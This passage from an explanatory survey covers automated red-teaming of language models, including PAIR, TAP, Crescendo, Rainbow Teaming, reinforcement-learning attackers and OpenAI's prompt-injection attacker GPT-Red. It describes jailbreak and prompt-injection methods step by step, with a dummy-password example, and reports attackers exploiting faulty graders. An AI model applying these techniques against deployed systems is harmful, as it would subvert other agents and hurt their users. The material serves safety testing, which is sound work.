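Using the target as its own attacker keeps the capability gap between them at zero, even when the developer releases a better version. Perez and colleagues did this when they used Gopher to attack a Gopher chatbot. OpenAI did something close to it by building GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and training it against other GPT models. However, a safety-trained target may refuse to attack itself, and the two copies share every blind spot.

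Some evidence supports using a model other than the target to write the attacks. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) found that attacks drafted by another model can succeed more often than those the target writes against itself, although which other model worked best depended on the set-up.

A related model may also be useful for the attacker to practise on when the tester has limited access to the real target. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained an attacker against the small model Qwen2.5-7B and succeeded on 88% of HarmBench goals in a single try. The same attacker succeeded on 64% against the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, but only 45% against Llama 3.1 8B and 43% against gpt-oss-20b. The paper concludes that models in one family share some of their safety weaknesses.

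Another explanation is that the two unrelated models were harder to jailbreak. Differences in difficulty could also explain why a second attacker, trained against Gemma 3 27B, succeeded on 77% of goals against that model but 81% against the smaller Gemma 3 4B, which it had never practised on. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need to compare how attackers trained against different model families perform against the same target.

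None of these experiments varies the attacker's family while keeping its ability constant, so they can't show that an unrelated attacker is better in general. The safer choice is to use several attackers from different developers, including at least one about as capable as the target, and to report an ASR for each. Hagendorff and colleagues' best attacker, DeepSeek-R1, succeeded on 63 of the 70 requests, and their four attackers together succeeded on 68. Some of those five extra successes may have come from the additional attempts, since four attackers held four times as many conversations as one. A tester can check this by giving the best single attacker as many conversations as the whole group had.

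## Generating attack prompts by instruction and search

A tester can use an attacker model without training it. The simplest way is to instruct the model to write a batch of prompts, then send them all to the target. The alternative is a search, in which a program runs the attacker repeatedly and uses the results so far to decide what the attacker should write next. Both methods leave the attacker's weights unchanged, so they also work with a commercial model available only through a public interface.

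### Writing prompts in bulk

In few-shot expansion, one of the methods in the Gopher experiment, the tester gives the attacker a handful of examples and asks for more prompts of the same kind, then removes duplicates and stops at a chosen number. The tester queries the target only to test the prompts, once for each. The method's success rate on Gopher was roughly double that of zero-shot prompting, but the examples came from questions that the team had already tried on the target, so finding them had also required queries.

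Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, argue that prompts built from examples stay too close to them in meaning. Their method starts from personas instead, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, such as an engineer who maintains satellites. It has four steps:

1. The attacker, Mistral Large 2, writes questions from the personas' points of view that might indirectly draw out risky information. Six small open models answer 50,000 of these questions, and each question scores one point for every model that gives an unsafe reply.
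2. The team trains a verifier, based on Llama 3 8B, to predict this score from the question alone.
3. The attacker writes many more questions, and the verifier picks out those it expects to score 5 or 6.
4. The attacker revises the weak questions and the verifier scores them again. The team ran three rounds of this.

The verifier replaces target queries in the last two steps, but training it took 300,000 replies from the six models. It therefore saves queries only if a tester screens far more than 50,000 questions. It also makes mistakes. Only 68% of the test questions it predicted would work on at least four of the six models actually did.

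Most of the attacker's questions are useless, even with personas. The verifier gave a score of 5 or 6 to 373 of 100,000 questions written with personas and to only 26 of 100,000 written without them. Revision had a better yield, with the first round producing 618 questions that scored 5 or 6 from 50,000 that had scored 0. These 618 succeeded against GPT-4o in 61.5% of attempts, compared with 6.0% for the originals, but part of that gap is because the team kept only the revisions that the verifier rated highly.

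In the main experiment, eight larger models each answered the 820 questions that had a score of 6 once. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged 81.8% of GPT-4o's replies and 43.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to be unsafe. These figures are hard to interpret because AutoRed has no base prompt. Without a harmful request to compare a reply with, Llama Guard 2 can judge only whether the reply is unsafe in general. In one of the paper's own examples, a dog owner asks for home remedies to use instead of antibiotics, and the reply suggests honey and colloidal silver but repeatedly recommends seeing a vet. Human experts mostly agreed with Llama Guard 2 on a sample of 200 items, but they were following the same guidelines. A high rate of "unsafe" replies to questions like this doesn't mean that a determined attacker could get specific dangerous information.

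### Refining a prompt with PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which starts from a specific goal and uses the target's replies to improve the attack. The attacker receives the goal and instructions built around role play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. It writes a prompt and a short assessment of how the prompt improves on earlier ones. The target replies, and the judge returns 1 or 0. If the score is 0, the program sends the prompt, reply and score back to the attacker, which then writes another prompt.

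One such sequence is called a stream. It stops at the first success or after K rounds. A tester can run N streams in parallel, which takes at most N × K target queries per goal. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of up to three rounds each, or at most 90 queries per goal.

In the dummy-password test, two rounds of one stream might look like this:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker receives | The goal and a description of the assistant | The same, plus its first prompt, the reply and the score of 0 |
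| Attacker writes | A request presented as a routine check, with a note on why it might work | A request for help with a set-up form, with a note that the first attempt sounded like a test |
| Target receives | Its standing instructions and the first prompt | Its standing instructions and the second prompt |
| Target replies | It refuses, but offers help with account set-up | It fills in the form, including the password |
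| Judge receives | The reply and the correct password | The reply and the correct password |
| Judge returns | 0 | 1, which ends the stream |

The score of 0 shows only that the attempt failed. The refusal is more useful because it mentions a subject the assistant is willing to discuss. The target has no memory of the first round, so repeated attempts can't make it more cautious. The attacker never receives the judge's copy of the password. If the judge also returned a written explanation, the tester would need to make sure the explanation didn't contain the password.

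The original PAIR experiments, now dated, used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, as goals. With Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker, Llama Guard as the judge and a limit of 90 queries, PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals against Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 7B and 0% against Claude 2.1. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the target's gradients to search for a string of tokens and needs no attacker model, succeeded on 56% of goals against Vicuna with about 256,000 queries per goal.

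Refinement contributed less to these results than the method's name suggests. Role-play instructions accounted for 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna. Successes were most likely in the first or second round, and beyond 50 rounds the attacker tended to get stuck in a loop. A tester with 90 queries is therefore usually better off running many short streams than a few long ones.

### Searching a tree of prompts with TAP

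Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR so that the attacker tries several revisions of each prompt and a second model discards the weak ones. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) takes a goal and three settings, which are the number of revisions per prompt (b), the number of prompts to keep after each round (w) and the maximum number of rounds (d). Each round works as follows:

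1. The attacker writes b revisions of every prompt it still has.
2. An evaluator model removes revisions that no longer ask for the original goal.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as success and ends the search.
4. If there was no success, the program keeps the w prompts with the highest scores.

The team used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. TAP can send 4 queries in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight, so the maximum is 340 per goal. It usually sends far fewer because the evaluator removes many prompts before the target receives them. Even against Llama 2 7B, where TAP failed on 96% of goals, it averaged 66 queries.

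In the password test, the evaluator might remove a draft that asks for advice on choosing a strong password, because the target would answer it without revealing the secret. Such drafts waste queries and, worse, can take up the ten places and push out prompts that are still aimed at the goal.

An experiment on GPT-4 Turbo supports this explanation. The full method succeeded on 84% of 50 goals with an average of 22.5 queries. Without pruning off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% and averaged 55.4 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on only 48%, even though the team repeated that version up to 40 times per goal. The difference between 84% and 72% is six goals, so the evidence that pruning raises the success rate is weaker than the evidence that it saves queries.

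In the main experiment, whose results are also historical, TAP succeeded on 90% of goals against GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 39.6. Both methods used Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge, with 50 goals from AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests. PAIR used exactly 60.0 queries per goal against Llama 2, where it never succeeded, so its limit was probably 60, well below TAP's 340. This difference matters most for resistant targets. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of goals and PAIR on 24%, but TAP sent about twice as many queries.

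### Steering a conversation with Crescendo

PAIR and TAP send each prompt in a new conversation, while Crescendo relies on the target's earlier replies in the same conversation. The method, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, starts with a harmless question related to the goal. Each later message builds on the target's last reply and moves slightly closer to the real request. In the password test, the attacker might first ask how the assistant works, then what kinds of settings it has, and then about a setting the assistant mentioned.

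The automated version takes a goal and a description of the method with examples. After each turn, the attacker receives the target's latest reply, a summary of the conversation and the judge's score. If the target refuses, the program deletes the refused question from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's, and the attacker can then try something else. A run ends when the judge reports success or after ten rounds. The team made ten runs per goal, which allows about 100 target queries.

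Backtracking requires an interface that lets the user edit the conversation. If a product keeps refused questions in its history, or ends a conversation after several refusals, a test with backtracking will overstate the risk from ordinary users. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) points out that Crescendo also works less well on a target that keeps little or no history.

A small experiment suggests why the gradual approach works. Russinovich and colleagues tried to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated a 99.9% chance that the model would comply if it was first asked two questions about the history of swearing. Skipping the first question reduced this to 17.3%, and naming the word in the final request, instead of referring back to it, reduced it to below 1%. They based these estimates on the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather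 than "I", and tested only one example on one model, so the exact percentages mean little. But the large drop fits the idea that the model's own earlier text makes it more likely to comply.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 was the target, the attacker and the judge. Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs on 50 AdvBench goals, and for 98% of the goals at least one of ten runs succeeded. These figures are also historical. Crescendo did much worse against GPT-4o in Novikova and colleagues' 2026 comparison. That doesn't prove that GPT-4o is harder to steer, because the comparison also used different goals, a different number of runs, and Mistral attackers that were probably weaker than GPT-4.

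Papers use the name "Crescendo" for different procedures. *PsychoPass* (2026) allows eight turns and two backtracks, and counts a score of 0.8 out of 1 as success. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses five turns, the first four taken from a prepared bank of prompts and the last a multiple-choice question. To interpret an attack success rate (ASR) for Crescendo, readers need to know which procedure produced it.

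PAIR has the same problem. Three papers report different results for it against GPT-4:

| Source | Goals | Attacker | Judge | PAIR's success against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | 100 from JailbreakBench | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama Guard | 48% of goals |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 | 60% of goals |
| Russinovich and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with a second GPT-4 check | 40% of runs; 76% of goals in ten runs |

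The target differed as well, since Chao and colleagues tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and Mehrotra and colleagues one from June 2023.

Similar searches still work against newer models. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, although it could send many more queries per goal than PAIR, TAP or Crescendo.

### Filling a grid with Rainbow Teaming

PAIR and TAP return one prompt per goal and may use the same trick every time. Quality-diversity search tries to find a good prompt of every kind instead. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) sorts prompts into a grid of ten risk types by ten attack styles. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far for that combination.

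A small grid with harmless goals might look like this after a few hundred iterations. The scores are invented and run from 0, for a prompt that never works, to 1.

| Type of risk | Role play | Claimed authority | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing the dummy password | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Giving a withheld homework answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Promising an unauthorised refund | 0.5 | empty | 0.1 |

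At each iteration, the program picks a prompt at random, for example the role-play prompt for the password. It also picks a cell to improve, favouring weak ones, such as claimed authority for the homework answer. The attacker, which the paper calls the mutator, rewrites the prompt twice, first to change the type of risk and then to change the style. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original's.

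Otherwise, the target answers the new prompt, and the judge compares this reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell. It repeats this several times, in both orders, and takes a majority vote. If the new prompt wins, it replaces the old one, and the score in that cell might rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The search ends after a fixed number of iterations. Each new prompt that reaches the target requires one query to it, plus the judge's comparisons.

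Moving prompts between cells helps because an attack that works for one type of risk may need only small changes to work for another. In Samvelyan and colleagues' experiments, the full method outperformed both a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that revised prompts only within their own cell.

The main experiment ran for 2,000 iterations against Llama 2 7B, with Llama 2 70B as both mutator and judge. GPT-4, which took no part in the search, then judged 92% of the 100 prompts in the final grid successful. The search had already discarded many weaker prompts, so this figure isn't comparable with a percentage of attempts. Removing the check for similar wording raised it to 99%, but the search began to reuse the same effective prompts in several cells. Self-BLEU, the measure of overlap used in the Gopher experiment, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

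The team also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR on JailbreakBench, using the same attacker model for both. With Llama Guard as the judge, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 of the 100 goals and PAIR on 11. With JailbreakBench's own classifier, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 7 and PAIR on 1. Rainbow Teaming did better under both judges, but its success count depended heavily on which judge was used.

### Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming

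*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger grid, with 14 types of risk and 11 attack styles. Its method, QDRT, changes the attackers' weights by training four small GPT-2 models, each specialising in some of the styles, and stores prompts for this training in the grid. Rainbow Teaming assumes that the mutator has produced the style it was asked for, whereas QDRT uses a judge to identify the style and puts the prompt in the matching cell.

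The paper reports two measures of a grid. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt, and the QD-Score is the sum of the scores in all the cells. In the small grid above, coverage is 8 out of 9, or 89%, and the QD-Score is 3.3. Replacing the 0.2 with 0.6 raises the QD-Score to 3.7 and leaves coverage unchanged. Putting a prompt that scores 0.05 in the empty cell would raise coverage to 100% even though that prompt almost never works, so coverage should always be reported with a measure of success.

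Against Llama 3.1 8B, QDRT reached a QD-Score of 102.2 out of a possible 154 after 5,000 training steps, with 96% coverage. Rainbow Teaming reached 32.1 with 40% coverage. Llama Guard 3 scored the replies, and GPT-4.1 identified the attack styles.

This comparison gives QDRT an advantage. Rainbow Teaming began with public prompts that had a QD-Score of 6.6, while the QDRT attackers first learned from a set of prompts that scored 29.6 after the team improved it with PAIR. Attackers fine-tuned on the improved set scored between 43 and 64 before any reinforcement learning. GFlowNets, another method of training attackers, is a better comparison because it had the same starting point as QDRT. It reached 80.2, so QDRT still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

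### A reusable dataset or a search for one target

A stored set of prompts takes a lot of effort to build but little to reuse. Running all 7,162 AutoRed questions on a new model takes one query per question. Running PAIR on 100 goals can take 9,000 queries and TAP 34,000, and the tester has to repeat the search for every target. However, stored prompts that were selected against one model can make that model look weaker than others.

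How well a set of attack prompts works on other models depends on the model it was developed against. Of the prompts that Rainbow Teaming developed against Llama 2 7B, 64% also succeeded against Mistral 7B, but only 1% of those developed against Mistral succeeded against Llama 2. A tester who wants a reusable set should therefore develop it against the most resistant models available. AutoRed similarly keeps only questions that its verifier predicts will work on at least five of six models.

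Prompts that work well on their own may still be poor starting points for another attack. Diao and colleagues used AutoRed questions as seeds for the attack methods AutoDAN and CodeChameleon. The reported attack success rate was lower than with the original seeds in all four comparisons, although the paper describes the result as an improvement.

The main weakness of a stored set is that a developer can train a model to resist it without making it equally resistant to new attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 Rainbow Teaming prompts. The attack success rate on 300 other prompts from the same method fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the team ran a new search against the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the final grid succeeded.

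A stored set is therefore suitable for comparing models, but a developer needs to run a new search against the repaired model to learn whether a repair will withstand a persistent attacker. PAIR or TAP is a good fit for a product that answers single messages, and Crescendo for one that holds conversations. A grid search is more useful when the developer doesn't know which kind of attack to expect.

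## Training a model to attack other models

Instruction and search leave the attacker's weights unchanged, so what works against one target doesn't carry over to the next unless the tester puts it in the prompt. Training changes the weights, which takes a lot of compute at the start, but the trained attacker can then write thousands of new attacks with little compute. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an attack, receives a reward based on the result, and becomes more likely to write attacks like those that earned a high reward. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning for the attacker that tests its browser agent, partly because human attackers also try strategies and repeat the ones that work.

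### The reward and the penalty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the standard objective, which Perez and colleagues also used on Gopher, in roughly this form:

maximise the average of R(y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the attacker, π₀ is the model it started as, y is the target's reply and R(y) is the judge's score for that reply. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker has drifted from π₀. If training makes a prompt 20 times as likely as it was under π₀, that prompt adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to the divergence each time the attacker writes it. A larger weight β penalizes drift more heavily. Without the penalty, the attacker could end up writing gibberish that happens to score well.

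Neither term rewards variety. To see the effect, suppose an untrained attacker in the dummy-password test writes three kinds of prompt that work, each 10% of the time, and useless prompts the other 70%. Treat each kind as a single prompt whose reward is its success rate. The attacker that maximises the objective then writes each prompt x with a probability proportional to π₀(x) · e^(R/β), which gives these shares:

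| | Routine check (works 90% of the time) | Set-up form (80%) | Role play (70%) | Useless prompts (0%) | ASR (% of attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 24 |
| β = 1 | 18% | 16% | 15% | 51% | 39 |
| β = 0.1 | 66% | 24% | 9% | under 0.1% | 86 |
| β = 0.02 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 90 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 gains four percentage points, but the attacker almost stops writing two attacks that work most of the time. A developer who fixed only the weakness to routine checks would leave the other two weaknesses open. Real training can be worse than this calculation, which assumes that the attacker has tried every attack. In practice, training reinforces whichever attack the attacker finds first. The attacker then seldom tries the others, so any better one goes undiscovered.

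In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a basic reinforcement learning algorithm to train an attacker against Gemma 2B, a small open model. Of 1,024 prompts, 98% drew a toxic reply, but the prompts were almost identical, so the figure is close to the success rate of a single prompt. When the team tried the prompts on ten other models, 91% succeeded against Mistral 7B and none succeeded against the other nine.

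Raising β restores some variety but makes the attacks less successful. Hong and colleagues tried several values, and none combined variety and success as well as adding new terms to the reward did.

### Rewarding new attacks

The method that Hong and colleagues call curiosity-driven red teaming extends the objective as follows, where each λ is a weight:

R(y) − β · KL(π, π₀) − λ₀ · ln π(x) + λ₁ · B₁(x) + λ₂ · B₂(x)

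The entropy bonus, −ln π(x), is larger for prompts the attacker was unlikely to write. The novelty rewards B₁ and B₂ fall as a prompt becomes more similar to the attacker's earlier prompts, B₁ in wording and B₂ in meaning.

Unlike the entropy bonus, the novelty rewards depend on what the attacker has already written. An attacker can keep collecting the entropy bonus by choosing at random among the same three password attacks. With the novelty rewards, the hundredth routine check earns less than the first, and eventually a less reliable but unfamiliar attack earns a higher total reward. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but did not affect variety in wording.

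The attacker was GPT-2, a small model with 137 million parameters. When the target had to continue film reviews, the curious attacker provoked toxic text about as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but its prompts were much more varied. It was also more successful against two instruction-following models, probably because an attacker that settles on one prompt stops looking for better ones.

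Hong and colleagues also report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B, a model with safety training. I doubt that all of these were real failures. In one of the four examples they print, the attacker asks what a child can do for a parent, and the target answers that children can't provide any form of support. The classifier gave this reply a toxicity score of 85%. In another, the target denies that college football is a real activity, and the classifier gave that reply 51%. Both answers are strange, but few people would call the second one toxic. A reward for novelty may make this problem worse, since it pushes the attacker toward unfamiliar kinds of text, which the classifier is more likely to misjudge.

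When Lee and colleagues trained an attacker with novelty rewards against the same Llama model, using Llama Guard as the judge, they found no successful prompts. The different judge may explain part of the disagreement. Tuning may too, because the novelty rewards' weights have to be high enough to matter but low enough that the attacker still learns to succeed. *DiveR-CT* (2024), which proposes another way of training varied attackers, adds that novelty rewards based on past prompts lose their effect as training goes on. One possible reason is that a single repeat makes little difference when the attacker has already produced tens of thousands of prompts.

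### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, has a different aim from ordinary reinforcement learning. It tries to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee and colleagues train the attacker to minimise this loss:

(ln [Z · π(x) / R(x)])²

R(x) is now the reward for prompt x, and Z is an estimate, learned during training, of the total reward of all possible prompts. The loss is zero when π(x) = R(x)/Z. In the password example, if the reward were the success rate, Z would be 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. The attacker would then write the routine check 37.5% of the time, the set-up form 33% and role play 29%, and 81% of its attempts would succeed. If it wrote the routine check 60% of the time, the loss would push that share back down, whereas training that only maximized success would push it up.

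Lee and colleagues use a more complex reward, which multiplies the judge's probability of harm, raised to the power 1/β, by the probability that the starting model would write the prompt, raised to the power 1/γ. The second factor favours natural language. With β = 0.1, the success rates in the example are raised to the tenth power, and the shares become 72%, 22% and 6%. GFlowNet training therefore still involves a trade-off between success and variety, and Lee and colleagues found the settings hard to get right. Against Gemma 2B, the GFlowNet attacker succeeded in 12% of attempts, compared with 18% for an untrained GPT-2 given five example attacks.

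They improved this with a second stage. During the first stage, a program saved every prompt that scored above a threshold for both harm and naturalness. The team then went back to the original model and trained it to imitate the saved prompts, giving those that barely passed the same weight as the best one. This training therefore didn't push the attacker to concentrate on a single prompt. In a run against Llama 2 7B, the second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

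| Attacker trained against Gemma 2B | Success on Gemma 2B (% of attempts) | Range on ten other models (% of attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning | 98 | 0 to 91 |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 0 | 0 |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 12 | 4 to 44 |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85 | 23 to 77 |

The two-stage attacker scored 13 points lower on its own target but worked on all ten of the others. When Gemma was trained to refuse the two-stage attacker's prompts, it resisted the other attackers' prompts better than versions trained on any other set. Those versions remained vulnerable to the two-stage attacker.

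*DiveR-CT* argues that GFlowNet training doesn't encourage a search for new kinds of attack, because the model can sample in proportion only to rewards it has already found. The second stage doesn't fix this, because it only imitates the prompts saved in the first. The first stage still saved 9,021 prompts against Llama 2 7B, so the problem didn't stop the method from working there, but a more resistant target would provide fewer rewards to start from.

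### Writing the goals before training

Variety can also come from the goals, as in OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Before training starts, a language model writes many goals, each with an instruction and criteria for success. The instruction goes into the attacker's prompt with an example attack, and the criteria define the reward for that goal.

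In one of the paper's harmless examples, the attacker's goal is to make an AI persuade its user to exercise daily. The judge for that goal checks only for encouragement to exercise. If the next goal is to obtain a dummy password, repeating the exercise attack earns no reward, so the attacker can't rely on a single kind of failure. It could still use the same trick for every goal, so the "multi-step" part of the method has the attacker make several attempts and rewards it for attacks that differ from its earlier ones.

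*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, which NVIDIA researchers published in April 2026, tests whether an attacker trained on many goals can pursue ones it has never seen. The researchers took goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. For each goal, a large Qwen3 model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a rubric for judging replies. They then trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on about 36,000 of the resulting prompts. Its reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output that didn't contain an attack in the right format.

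| Goals | Judge | Untrained Qwen3-8B (% of attempts) | Trained attacker (% of attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Language model with a rubric | 33.89 | 85 |
| New | garak's detectors | 20.87 | 29.35 |

Training helped on new goals, but by 8 points instead of 51. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from the goals, because the judge changed as well. The detectors mostly search for fixed patterns and can miss a success that takes an unexpected form. Both attackers scored zero on some new goals because the large model had rewritten the goal so heavily that the attacker was no longer aiming at what the detector checked.

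The table shows the trained attacker that did best on familiar goals. Another version, trained only against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on new goals. Success on some new goals peaked before training ended, which suggests that the attacker was becoming too specialised. A developer who wants a general attacker should keep some goals out of training and use them to decide when to stop.

The NVIDIA team also tried rewarding variety. In some runs this improved both variety and success on new goals, but it made training less stable, and other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Without that reward, the trained attackers' successful prompts were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. An attacker trained on one goal, with a garak detector as the reward, wrote simpler attacks and more often exploited faults in the detector. Training on many goals seemed to protect against this.

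### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies these ideas on a far larger scale. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for the whole reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and describes the training run as the largest that any developer has documented for safety.

Most of the training concerns indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's threat model, the attacker can change either one tool response, such as a search result or an email, or a few ordinary files, but not privileged material such as the user's file of standing instructions. It normally has the user's latest message and the original content it is replacing, and it can send the target a limited number of test queries. After a query, it sometimes receives a full record of what the target did and the probabilities the target assigned to each token. Few outside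 attackers would get that much feedback. Other training tasks cover direct injection and jailbreaks.

OpenAI calls the method self-play. The attacker and a varied group of target models train at the same time, in rounds of seven steps:

1. A program picks a task for the target, with a conversation, a set of files and one of several target models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the target delete a directory.
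3. The attacker tests drafts on the target, revises them and submits one final attack. The drafts don't count towards the reward.
4. Automatic checks examine the attack. If it breaks the rules, the attacker's reward is 0.
5. The program inserts a valid attack at the chosen place, and the target continues its task from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
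7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The target's reward in step 6 has to include the user's task. Otherwise it could win every round by ignoring all documents.

The checks in step 4 prevent the attacker from winning in ways that no real attacker could. Suppose the assistant with the dummy password opens a document that the attacker controls. If the attacker could also rewrite the assistant's standing instructions, it would get the password every time, and neither model would learn anything about attacks made through documents. The checks can also enforce a length limit or the expected format of a tool response. For jailbreaks, OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden information and ask the target only to translate it.

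Some bad attacks were still counted as successes in OpenAI's experiments. One target had instructions not to use Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI says its trained attackers commonly exploited such ambiguous cases, so some successes in training were errors by the grader.

Training against one target often led to mode collapse, as in the earlier experiments. OpenAI instead used many targets that resisted different kinds of attack, so the attacker had to look for each target's particular weakness. In a trial with nine fixed targets, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which OpenAI takes as evidence of variety. This result alone is ambiguous, because Lee and colleagues' collapsed attacker also wrote prompts that failed on nearly all other targets. However, OpenAI's attacker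 found separate attacks for several targets, while theirs had one prompt for one target.

When OpenAI trained only the attacker and not the target, the attacker became good at beating the particular target it practised on, but it did worse against unfamiliar ones and was more likely to collapse. When both were trained, the attacker's success rate rose each time it found a new strategy and fell once the target learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker generally did better than earlier ones against every version of the target, so the attacker wasn't just forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones.

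### Tests on unfamiliar systems

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent that takes orders and sets prices. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The test covered only one system, and an outsider might not have such a close simulation, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a deployed agent.

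A test on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is more useful for judging the effect of training. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 without the attack training each had three runs at ten data-theft tasks. Both had the same tools and could apply lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to solve harder ones. The difference is probably due to the training, since OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5.

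GPT-Red was trained less on images, jailbreaks and attacks that take several turns, so these results give little evidence of how well it would do on those.

### What the 84% and the 13% count

The best-known result comes from OpenAI's copy of the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and people succeeded in 13%. The company's technical paper describes the same comparison in terms of average attack success rates. When hundreds of people attack the same scenarios, the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds can be very different from the average success rate.

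The contest had 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved agents using tools, 15 coding agents and 8 agents operating a computer screen. Each scenario specified a user's task, a place for the attack and a harmful action. Contestants could try an attack on a target and read the response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. In 32 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the action and a language model confirmed that the agent's final answer met further criteria, which always included hiding the attack from the user. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes across 13 models.

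These data allow four ways of calculating a success rate for people:

| Measure | What the contest implies for GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|
| Successes as a share of all attempts | At most 8.5%, the rate for the weakest model |
| Share of scenarios with at least one success | At least 32% |
| Successes as a share of submissions | 12.8% for all models together |
| Success of stored attacks when rerun on a model | Between 2.5% and 53%, the range across models |

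The 32% is a lower bound calculated from the benchmark that the organisers built from the contest. The benchmark contains 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine per scenario, so people must have succeeded in at least 13 of at most 41 scenarios. The true share is higher because GPT-5.1 joined the contest only for its second main wave and so faced fewer scenarios.

The 13% figure for people is therefore too high to be their success rate per attempt. It is also too low to be the share of scenarios in which someone succeeded, unless OpenAI's copy left out most of the scenarios that people had broken. Most likely, OpenAI reran stored human attacks on GPT-5.1, since the paper describes removing the human-written attack from each environment and having a model write a new one. If so, the human figure is the success rate of individual attacks, most of which had originally worked on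 some other model. Only 109 of the 2,679 attacks in the organisers' benchmark came from successes against GPT-5.1.

GPT-Red's 84% is the success rate of its best drafts, because it could test drafts on GPT-5.1 before choosing one to submit. If GPT-Red tries 20 drafts in one scenario and submits the only one that works, its result is 100%. If 20 people each send one attack and one succeeds, their average is 5%, even though both sides had one success in 20 tries. A fair comparison also requires both sides to meet the same standard for hiding the attack.

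OpenAI's own results also support this, since GPT-5.5 only matched the human figure until it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 even with the same number of test queries. So the gap between 13% and 84% comes partly from being able to test drafts and partly from training.

I think the comparison shows that GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than GPT-5.5, and that one of its finished attacks is far more likely to work on GPT-5.1 than a typical attack from the contest. It doesn't show that GPT-Red beats all the contestants together, who broke somewhere between a third and all of the scenarios. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* overstates the evidence by claiming in its headline that this is "working better than humans ever did". OpenAI notes that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people. The human attacks date from the contest's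 first edition, in late 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers repeated the contest several times up to August 2026, so a new comparison could use more recent attacks.

A fairer test would give each person and each run of GPT-Red the same number of queries to the same target, then compare the share of scenarios in which each succeeded.

### How GPT-5.6 did

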